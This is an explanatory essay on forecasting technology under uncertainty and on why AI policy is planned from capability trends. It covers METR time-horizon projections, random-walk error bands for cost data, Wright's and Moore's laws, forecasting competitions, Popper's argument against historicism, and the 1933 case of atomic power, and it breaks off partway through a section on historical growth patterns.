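# Predicting technology under uncertainty, and why AI policy is planned from trends

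## Why policy has to be made before the evidence is in

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do, and roughly when. Governments have long used it to decide what to fund, build and regulate. Japan's government, for example, began large surveys of expert opinion on science and technology in 1970 and repeated them every five years for decades (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003).

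Nobody knows for certain what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do in three or five years, yet laws, safety preparations and public institutions can take that long to put in place. Many governments and their advisers therefore plan from trends. They measure the inputs that have driven AI progress so far, suppose those inputs keep growing for a few more years, and ask which capabilities would plausibly follow and what should be ready by then.

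### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write text, produce computer code and answer science questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct. They then add software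 around the model, such as a chat window or a web browser, and release it. An AI agent is a model with tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

The drivers of AI progress are the inputs that cause capabilities to rise. The most important technical ones are compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power that goes into a model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, and a better method gets the same result from less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than the company's GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on a range of tests. Data is the material the model learns from,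 some of it now artificial. All three depend on investment, and the compute for a single frontier training run already costs about $500 million.

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmarks make it possible to draw a trend, but some models' training data included the test questions, and good scores in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work. The time horizon comes closer to ordinary work than most measures. It is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate such as 50%.

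### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

People who discuss the future of AI make three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse, and the time horizon helps tell them apart. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) estimates that in February 2026 the best systems had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, at a success rate of around 50%.

A projection shows what would follow if certain assumptions held. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. Starting from 12 hours, the slower rate gives roughly 160 hours (four working weeks) by February 2028, and the faster rate gives about 570 hours (fourteen working weeks). Both calculations are correct, but they are not predictions, because they assume that the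 doubling continues and include no judgement on whether it will.

A forecast states how likely an outcome is. For example, an analyst might give a 60% chance that by February 2028 some AI system will complete month-long software tasks half the time. Anyone can check the outcome when the date comes, and can score the analyst's accuracy after enough such forecasts.

A scenario describes one possible future coherently enough for planners to test their plans against it. The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030, and deliberately assigns them no likelihoods. A planner can ask whether a ministry's cyber defences or retraining budget would be adequate if the time horizon stalled at a few days, or if it reached several months, without having to believe that either will happen.

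Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continues. This is a projection, and a minister who repeats it without that condition turns it into a forecast, which Bengio and colleagues did not make.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Attaching a probability to a forecast requires some basis for the number. The American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn, but can tell roughly how many in ten thousand will. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is too unlike any other. The arrival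 of a new AI capability mostly falls into the second category, because there is no large group of earlier AI industries in which to count how often growth stalled.

Knight also observed that a person facing a single decision will turn an opinion into a probability anyway and act on it. The analyst's 60% is such a probability. It can still be useful, because an observer can group many of one person's judgements, and Knight allowed that some regularity then appears. Scoring forecasters over many questions relies on the same idea.

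Policy analysts later described a harder case, deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other, what probabilities to give the uncertain quantities, and how to value the possible outcomes. AI policy meets all three conditions. Some experts expect shortages of data or energy to slow progress, while others expect AI systems to speed up AI research and so their own improvement. On probabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters. On values, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026),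 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

Deep uncertainty undermines the standard method of decision analysis, which lists the possible outcomes, weights each by its likelihood and picks the option with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues accept this method for many short-term problems, where analysts have a solid basis for the weights, but they were writing about horizons of 25 to 100 years. AI planners look only a few years ahead, yet the technology changes so much in that time that they face some of the same difficulties.

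### The timing problem

Waiting for evidence of a technology's harms can make the technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the leaded petrol. Now the harms are plain, but changing the car means changing the many other technologies that have grown up around it.

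Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that flexibility costs money and someone has to decide how much to buy. Even correctable decisions therefore need some foresight, but nobody in 1908 could have estimated, for example, the cost of monitoring air pollution. His answer to this problem was that foresight comes in degrees, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the motor car in 1908. Planning from trends depends on this point, because it requires only enough foresight to choose which preparations to pay for first.

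The historical record also makes the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds much of it successful. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as through combustion fumes, so regulators can anticipate those harms. Regulators have had more difficulty where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology's capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI has all three features to some degree. Some AI dangers are familiar, though. Malicious code that an AI system writes still has to exploit a flaw in somebody's software, and defenders already know how to find and repair such flaws.

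Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that fail or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that society would lose its power to steer technology. The evidence dilemma adds the danger that serious harm will occur before proof is available, even if steering is still possible. Several developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards without waiting to find out.

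The UK Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. According to figures the office cites, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office warns that this measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply equal autonomy elsewhere. Even so, this is a large change within the life of one planning document. Laws and testing institutes usually take longer to put in place than a planning document, because a law needs a vote in parliament and an institute needs specialist staff and access to the models.

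Evaluators struggle to keep up with model releases. METR says in its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity leads it to measure some models long after release and to skip others. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, put the time horizon of the best systems at just over two hours. By February 2026, when their report came out, the figure was 12 hours.

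### The argument for planning from trends

The case for acting on projections, in spite of all this uncertainty, has six premises.

1. Some measures must be started before the capability exists. If a measure takes three years to put in place, work on it has to begin three years before the need. At the slower of METR's two rates, the time horizon would grow nearly fiftyfold in that time.

2. No method can say with certainty which capabilities will come, or when. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, cites three-digit addition and subtraction, at which AI models did no better than chance until their performance jumped, with no particular way of predicting when.

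3. The drivers of AI have grown steadily and are likely to keep growing over the planning period. Bengio and colleagues judge continued exponential growth technically feasible until around 2030, although investors might stop paying for it.

4. Capabilities have risen regularly with the drivers. Macgillivray, who is sceptical of grand predictions, agrees that for more than a decade more data and more compute have generally produced better models.

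5. So the capabilities that continued growth would bring are plausible. This is an inference from the growth of the drivers and their link with capabilities, and it fails if either of those gives way.

6. A plausible capability with large consequences justifies preparation in proportion. A cheap precaution against a grave harm needs less support from the evidence than an expensive or restrictive one.

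Together, these premises imply that governments should begin proportionate preparations now, whether or not anyone accepts a particular date. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, compare this position with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis while still disagreeing about how likely it is. The researchers also hold that trends in compute and investment have real predictive value, which gives some support to the third premise. The military comparison supports the sixth premise less strongly, because it shows that planners behave this way but not whether they spend the money well.

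Macgillivray accepts that policy cannot wait but draws a different lesson. Rules should not presuppose any particular future capability, and lawmakers should concentrate on harms that AI already causes while leaving room to revise. Macgillivray's model is the American fuel-economy law of 1975. Congress set targets without knowing whether carmakers could meet them and left the Department of Transportation to work out with industry what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022, although the standards did not change from 1985 to 2011. The example is good evidence that lawmakers can act under uncertainty, but it is a less certain guide to AI. Congress already knew what it wanted to improve and how to measure it, whereas AI policymakers may have to prepare for an ability that no system has yet shown.

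Much of the disagreement is about what "plausible" means in the fifth premise. If it means only that nobody can rule a capability out, the argument would justify preparing for almost anything. If it means that a capability is fairly likely, planners need probabilities that the parties cannot agree on under deep uncertainty. Trends are supposed to provide a standard between these two, under which a capability is plausible if measured growth would produce it after continuing for a stated number of years.

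## How a trend is projected, and how fast the error grows

Planners who use trends to judge what is plausible need to know how analysts project growth and how far those projections usually miss. The best evidence comes from the prices of older technologies, from beer to memory chips, because researchers can check projections of them against later prices.

### Fitting a line on a logarithmic scale

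Trend extrapolation means fitting a rate of change to past data and assuming that rate will continue for a stated period. Analysts usually first plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line instead of the steepening curve it forms on an ordinary graph. Analysts then fit a line to the points, read the growth rate from its slope, and extend the line to the date of interest.

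A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The price fell by a factor of about 2,330. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, so over those 57 years the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.136 a year. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by 0.136 gives a halving time of about five years. For a growing quantity, the same division gives the doubling time. Extending the trend by ten years gives a price of about $0.21 in 2023.

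A projection depends on which stretch of data the analyst uses. Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year, and that rate gives a projected price of $0.29 in 2023. METR's two doubling times for the time horizon of AI systems differ for the same reason. At one rate the time horizon multiplies by about 3.6 each year, and at the other by about 6.9.

### A random walk with drift

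A fitted line gives one number for each future date and no indication of the likely error. To estimate the error, Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

For an improving technology, μ is negative. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size. If K is 0.3, then in about two years out of three the cost ends the year between 26% below and 35% above the level that drift alone would have produced.

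Unlike an ordinary fitted line, a random walk carries the full effect of a bad year into later projections. Suppose a shortage of raw material raises a price by 20%. An analyst using a fitted line assumes that the price will return to the old line once the shortage passes. An analyst using a random walk treats the 20% increase as permanent and starts the next projection from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

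It also makes the growth rate simple to estimate. The estimate is the average of the past yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, so this average equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years.

### Where the error comes from

A projection from this model can miss because new shocks will push the cost off its path and because the analyst may have misjudged the drift. Suppose the analyst has m past yearly changes and projects t years ahead.

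Each future year adds a shock with variance K². Independent shocks add up, so after t years they contribute a variance of tK².

The drift estimate is an average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. The analyst applies the estimate t times, which multiplies its error by t and the variance of that error by t². This adds t²K²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

The shocks that distorted the estimate lie in the past and are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions can simply be added:

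variance of the log error = K²(t + t²/m)

The variance of the forecast error has two parts. The part due to future shocks grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, and the part due to a misjudged growth rate grows with the square of the horizon. The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the past record. The following figures are illustrative and assume six past yearly changes (m = 6) and a volatility of 0.3.

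| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from misjudged growth | Standard deviation | Rough 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 1.9 times either way |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 2.6 times either way |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 4.6 times either way |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 7.7 times either way |

"4.6 times either way" means that if the line gives 100, the true value will probably lie between about 22 and 460. This range is too narrow because it treats K as known, whereas an analyst with six yearly changes has to estimate K from those same six numbers. To account for the uncertainty in that estimate, the analyst replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. This widens the four-year band to about 7.3 times either way.

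### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on yearly cost data, most of it from a Santa Fe Institute database. They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household goods and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell at very different rates, such as about 2% a year for milk and about 40% for transistors.

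They then ran a hindcast, a test in which the forecaster uses only data up to a past date and compares the forecasts with what happened. At every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five yearly changes and projected up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

Raw forecast errors for milk and transistors are not comparable because transistor prices are far more volatile. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility of its technology and by the growth in error that the theory predicts for that forecast horizon. The theory predicts that the rescaled errors will follow a single distribution across all technologies and horizons. With one adjustment they did, and the distribution was close to the predicted Student's t. A forecaster with a short record for one technology can therefore use data from the other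 52 to judge how wide the error band should be.

The adjustment is for correlated noise. The simple model treats each year's shock as independent of the last, but in the data a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying part of each shock over into the next year, and a carry-over of 0.63 matched the observed errors well. Without it, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The correction widens the band around the central projection without moving the projection itself. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give a shortcut for long records and distant horizons in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* With a carry-over of 0.63, it multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4. In the illustrative case, which has a short record, the full correction hardly changes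 the one-year band but widens the four-year band from 4.6 to about 6.9 times, before any allowance for an uncertain K.

The value of 0.63 is partly a result of tuning. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it reproduced the forecast errors, whereas averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which their statistical test rejected. But they fitted a single number to thousands of forecasts, and it matched the errors at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty.

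The choice of technologies matters more. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement, among them nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They made that selection using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error bands therefore describe technologies that improved, including some whose trend broke along the way. A forecaster who does not yet know whether a technology will improve should expect larger errors.

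The method can support a fairly confident forecast when the record is long. From 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Why short records matter for AI

Few measures of AI capability have close to 33 years of data. METR's faster doubling time is estimated from data since 2023, or about three yearly changes (m = 3). With the same illustrative volatility of 0.3, error in the estimated growth rate accounts for more than half of the variance four years ahead, and the 95% band extends a factor of about 6 above and below the forecast. With 20 yearly changes, that factor would be about 3.6.

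METR's faster projection is a time horizon of about 570 hours in February 2028, and the same assumptions give a range of roughly 200 to 1,700 hours around it. The slower rate gave 160 hours, just below that range, so the choice of which years to fit matters about as much as the chance variation the formula allows for.

Testing thirty models instead of ten over three years would average out more of the measurement error and give a better estimate of K, but it would not lengthen the record. Length matters because, in a random walk, the estimate of the growth rate depends only on where the record starts and ends. Farmer and Lafond found in their own data that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years. That is a reason to prefer METR's longer record, unless the growth rate has really changed since 2023. The formula cannot settle whether it has, because it assumes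 a constant growth rate.

A volatility of 0.3 may also be too low for AI. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, with volatility roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement rate. METR's slower doubling time corresponds to a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.3 a year, well above the 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. If the same pattern held for AI, its volatility, K, would be around 1. The pattern was found in cost data and may not hold for scores on software tasks, but it is a reason to distrust narrow error bands around a fast trend.

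### Progress with time or with production

The projections so far treat progress as a function of time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, instead relates cost to production. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

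The laws have different implications for policy. If progress depends on time alone, a government can wait for a technology to become cheap, but if it depends on production, the government can speed up progress by buying more of the technology.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts of Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One alternative, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on new data, a sign that it had fitted the noise.

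Devendra Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979. In most industries, cumulative production grows exponentially. If cost falls and production rises at constant percentage rates over time, cost also falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of production, whatever the cause. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the logarithm of the price of solar panels fell by 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first number by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, so each doubling of production went with a fall in price of about 23%. Estimating Wright's law directly gives the same exponent.

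Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws' forecasts for 51 products and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did slightly better, but the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying the true future production figures. They consider Moore's law just as good, and more convenient, for forecasting business as usual at a given date. Wright's law is better suited to estimating what would happen if production rose faster or slower, provided that production causes the fall in cost. That is hard to establish because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

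AI forecasts face the same difficulty. As long as training compute grows at a steady rate, a trend plotted against time and a trend plotted against compute will fit past data about equally well. Their projections will differ only when compute growth changes, which is when planners will most need to know which trend to trust.

### Experts compared with models

The main alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, in which researchers interview or survey specialists and record their estimates as ranges with probabilities. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both expert estimates and forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws against the observed 2019 costs of six energy technologies.

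The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the study. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Both approaches were too pessimistic, and for five technologies their central estimates were higher than what buyers were paying by 2019.

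Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general. Policies in many countries were pushing down the costs of clean energy technologies together, so surprises were likely to affect several of them at once. Experts also do not always overestimate costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

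Experts may be the only source of information about how a technology with no track record will develop. A partial solution is to ask them questions they can answer well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When the method's developers tested it on wind and solar power, the projected ranges overlapped largely or entirely with the actual costs.

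Research in this field has moved from single predictions to forecasts with a tested margin of error. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*, a chapter in a 2026 Santa Fe Institute volume, brings together a decade of this work at Oxford and sets out a research agenda. It covers costs, the spread of technologies and networks of patents. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-curves, in which growth eventually levels off, to the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. When they tested the method on past data, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even decades ahead.

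Even a tested margin of error depends on the analyst having chosen a suitable kind of model. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compares several defensible ways of applying Wright's law, such as assuming that manufacturers learn from each other worldwide or only within a region. The projected costs differed materially even when the assumed learning rate was the same, and the formula for the variance does not include this source of error.

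### Simple methods and damped trends

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised open competitions to test whether more sophisticated methods predict better than a model as crude as a straight line. Participants receive many series of past data, such as sales or economic statistics, and forecast values that the organisers have held back.

The competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 report by Makridakis and Michèle Hibon that simple methods performed well against statistically sophisticated ones. Leading statisticians replied that this was impossible. The first competition, in 1982, produced the same result on 1,001 series and also showed that the ranking of methods depends on how far ahead they forecast. The statistician Paul Newbold objected that no single competition could settle so complex a question, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition*,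 but later rounds repeated the finding.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fourth round, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that all six entries that relied purely on machine learning were less accurate than an average of a few simple methods. The two most accurate entries were also the first the organisers knew of to get their 95% ranges about right. Earlier methods had considerably understated the uncertainty.

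Complex methods can win when they have many related series to learn from. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) reports that machine-learning methods took the top places in the fifth round, which used sales data for thousands of similar retail products. A technology forecaster usually has one series of perhaps fifteen points, which is much closer to the conditions in which simple methods win.

One of the most successful simple methods is to assume that a trend will gradually fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, noted that most methods extend a trend at full strength over any forecast period, and that forecasts often improve if the forecaster weakens or ignores trends that are unlikely to last. In their damped trend, each year's growth is a fixed fraction of the previous year's. With a fraction of 0.9, the first four years contribute 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66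 of the estimated yearly growth, for a total of 3.1 years' worth instead of 4. The total never exceeds 9 years' worth, however long the forecast period.

Damping helps because an estimated growth rate partly reflects chance. A run of good years makes a trend look steeper than it is, and the resulting error builds up with every year of the projection, which is why it grows with the square of the horizon in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Damping limits that build-up, but it forecasts too little growth when the trend is real and lasting. Gardner and McKenzie (2011) explain in *Why the damped trend works* that fitting the method to data usually selects a simpler special case, such as an undamped trend or no trend, so the forecaster does not have to decide in advance how persistent the trend is.

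The case for damping is weaker for technology than for sales. Many business series have no lasting trend, whereas the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had improved for years. Their undamped projections showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to fall short of the projections. Meng and colleagues found the opposite error in energy, where undamped models predicted too little progress. The record of other technologies therefore gives no strong reason to assume that a trend will fade over three to five years.

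A damped projection is still an easy way to check how much a plan depends on growth continuing at its full rate. At METR's faster rate, damping the yearly growth by a fraction of 0.9 would lower the projected time horizon for February 2028 from about 570 hours to about 330, or from fourteen working weeks to eight. Preparations that are worthwhile for both horizons don't depend on which projection is right.

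## What extrapolation cannot foresee

The error bands in the last section allow for chance and for a misjudged growth rate, but not for a permanent change in the growth rate. No one can draw error bands for a technology that no one has thought of yet. These gaps are much of the reason for the second premise in the case for planning from trends, which is that no one can be certain which capabilities will come or when. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument for the same conclusion.

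### Popper's argument

Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws or rhythms that social scientists can use to predict what comes next. His main example was Karl Marx's theory that capitalism must break down into socialism. Popper summarized his argument in five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) separates these steps into two premises and three inferences.

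The first premise is that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Few people dispute this. Antibiotics, for example, lengthened people's lives, and nobody could have included them in a forecast before they were discovered.

The second premise is that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Popper thought this convincing in itself, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. For example, an engineer who could have described in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would have invented it. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but elsewhere he offered a formal one, which aimed to show that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He concluded that "no society can predict, scientifically, its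 own future states of knowledge" (quoted in *Karl Popper*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Popper inferred from these two premises that nobody can predict the future course of history. McDonough illustrates this inference with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day but could not know what farmers would later learn about growing food. Popper then concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

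In a passage of the preface reproduced in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He also exempted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. Projections are conditional predictions, so planners can use them consistently with Popper's argument, provided that they state the conditions.

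Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more troublesome for planners who rely on extrapolation. A scientific law holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper accepted that trends exist and that watching them is useful, but he held that a trend needs explaining and that nobody can base a scientific prediction on an unexplained one. A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows a trend without explaining it. This is the best reason for planners to study the drivers of AI progress as well as its results, since the trend depends on those drivers.

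The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by Hudelson (1980), who argued that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development cannot exist or cannot be known. For technology, the nearest candidate for such a law is Wright's law, but it is a weak one, because costs fall at different rates for different products, and analysts have to estimate each rate from the product's own past.

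### Predicting a rate without knowing the inventions

The usual reply to Popper is that a forecaster can predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing which inventions will improve it. Farmer and Lafond did this in their hindcasts, within the expected margin of error, without any information about cell designs or manufacturing methods. Gordon Moore's 1975 estimate of the doubling time also held up, though he could not have described the extreme ultraviolet light that manufacturers now use to print the finest features on a chip.

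Trend extrapolation works for much the same reason as fire insurance. Thousands of engineers try thousands of small improvements, and nobody can tell which will succeed, but their combined effect varies much less than the result of any single attempt. This is compatible with Popper's second premise, which is about the content of future knowledge, because some effects of that knowledge are predictable even when its content is not.

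The reply has limits. The forecaster needs a measure with a past record, and a technology that does not exist yet has none. The improvement also has to come from many modest contributions. If a single discovery can outweigh all the others, the total is no more predictable than that discovery. Extrapolation also produces only a number. From a projected time horizon of 160 hours, a minister can learn roughly how long a software task an AI system could complete, but not whether the system could find a dangerous flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

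### Atomic power in 1933

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

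Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next day, and it irritated him. By his own account, the answer came to him when he stopped at a traffic light on a walk. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split nucleus could split two more, and the reaction would sustain itself without a further supply of particles. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. He did not know which element would work, and his search for one failed. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium, and less than seven years later the United States exploded an atomic bomb.

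The case supports Popper's second premise. The outcome depended on a fact about uranium that nobody knew in 1933. The reply about rates does not apply here, because atomic energy had no record of useful output to extrapolate. An analyst who plotted the efficiency of particle accelerators would have agreed with Rutherford.

In 1933 Szilard could make a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, without predicting the discovery itself. He reasoned that if some element released two neutrons when it absorbed one, a chain reaction would be possible. He knew from this what to look for, and it was enough to justify a small precaution. In 1936 he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, more than two years before anyone knew that uranium would work. A government could hardly have justified a bomb programme on the same evidence. Rutherford was right about the method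 he knew, but he wrongly assumed that every possible method had the same limits.

### How an S-curve hides inside an exponential

Extrapolation can also fail without any surprise discovery, when growth runs into a ceiling. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room that is left. Halfway to the ceiling, growth runs at half its original rate. For a quantity that starts at 1, initially doubles every year and has a ceiling of 100, the value after t years is

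100 / (1 + 99/2ᵗ)

The table compares this curve with one that has a ceiling of 1,000 and with growth that has no ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year 3 the three curves are within 7% of each other. At the illustrative volatility of 0.3 from the last section, an ordinary year moves the value four or five times that much. Even in year 5, with a quarter of the ceiling reached, the gap between 24 and 32 is no larger than one typical bad year would produce.

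Several years of data help less than one might expect, because the shocks accumulate too. After six years their combined standard deviation is about 0.73 on the logarithmic scale, while the gap between 39 and 64 is 0.49. The gap exceeds the noise only in year 7, when the quantity has passed half its ceiling and can no longer double. An analyst who announces a plateau after each bad year will usually be wrong, but one who waits until the plateau is clear in the data will learn of it when most of the growth is over.

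Fitting an S-curve to early data does not reveal the ceiling, since ceilings of 100 and 1,000 fit the first three years equally well. Wagenvoort and colleagues did forecast the spread of technologies with S-curves, but the spread of mobile phones has a fairly obvious limit in the number of people who might want one. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task an AI system can complete. Information about a ceiling usually has to come from outside the trend data, from physics or the supply of a necessary input.

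### Four patterns from the history of technology

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four ways AI progress might go, from stalling to accelerating, and matches each with a historical analogue (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026).

The speed of passenger aircraft is an example of stalled progress. It rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, which made faster flight impractical for ordinary passengers. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but at fares that few could pay. The limit was due to cost as much as physics, and an aeronautical engineer in 1960 could have foreseen it, although a line fitted to past speeds did not show it.

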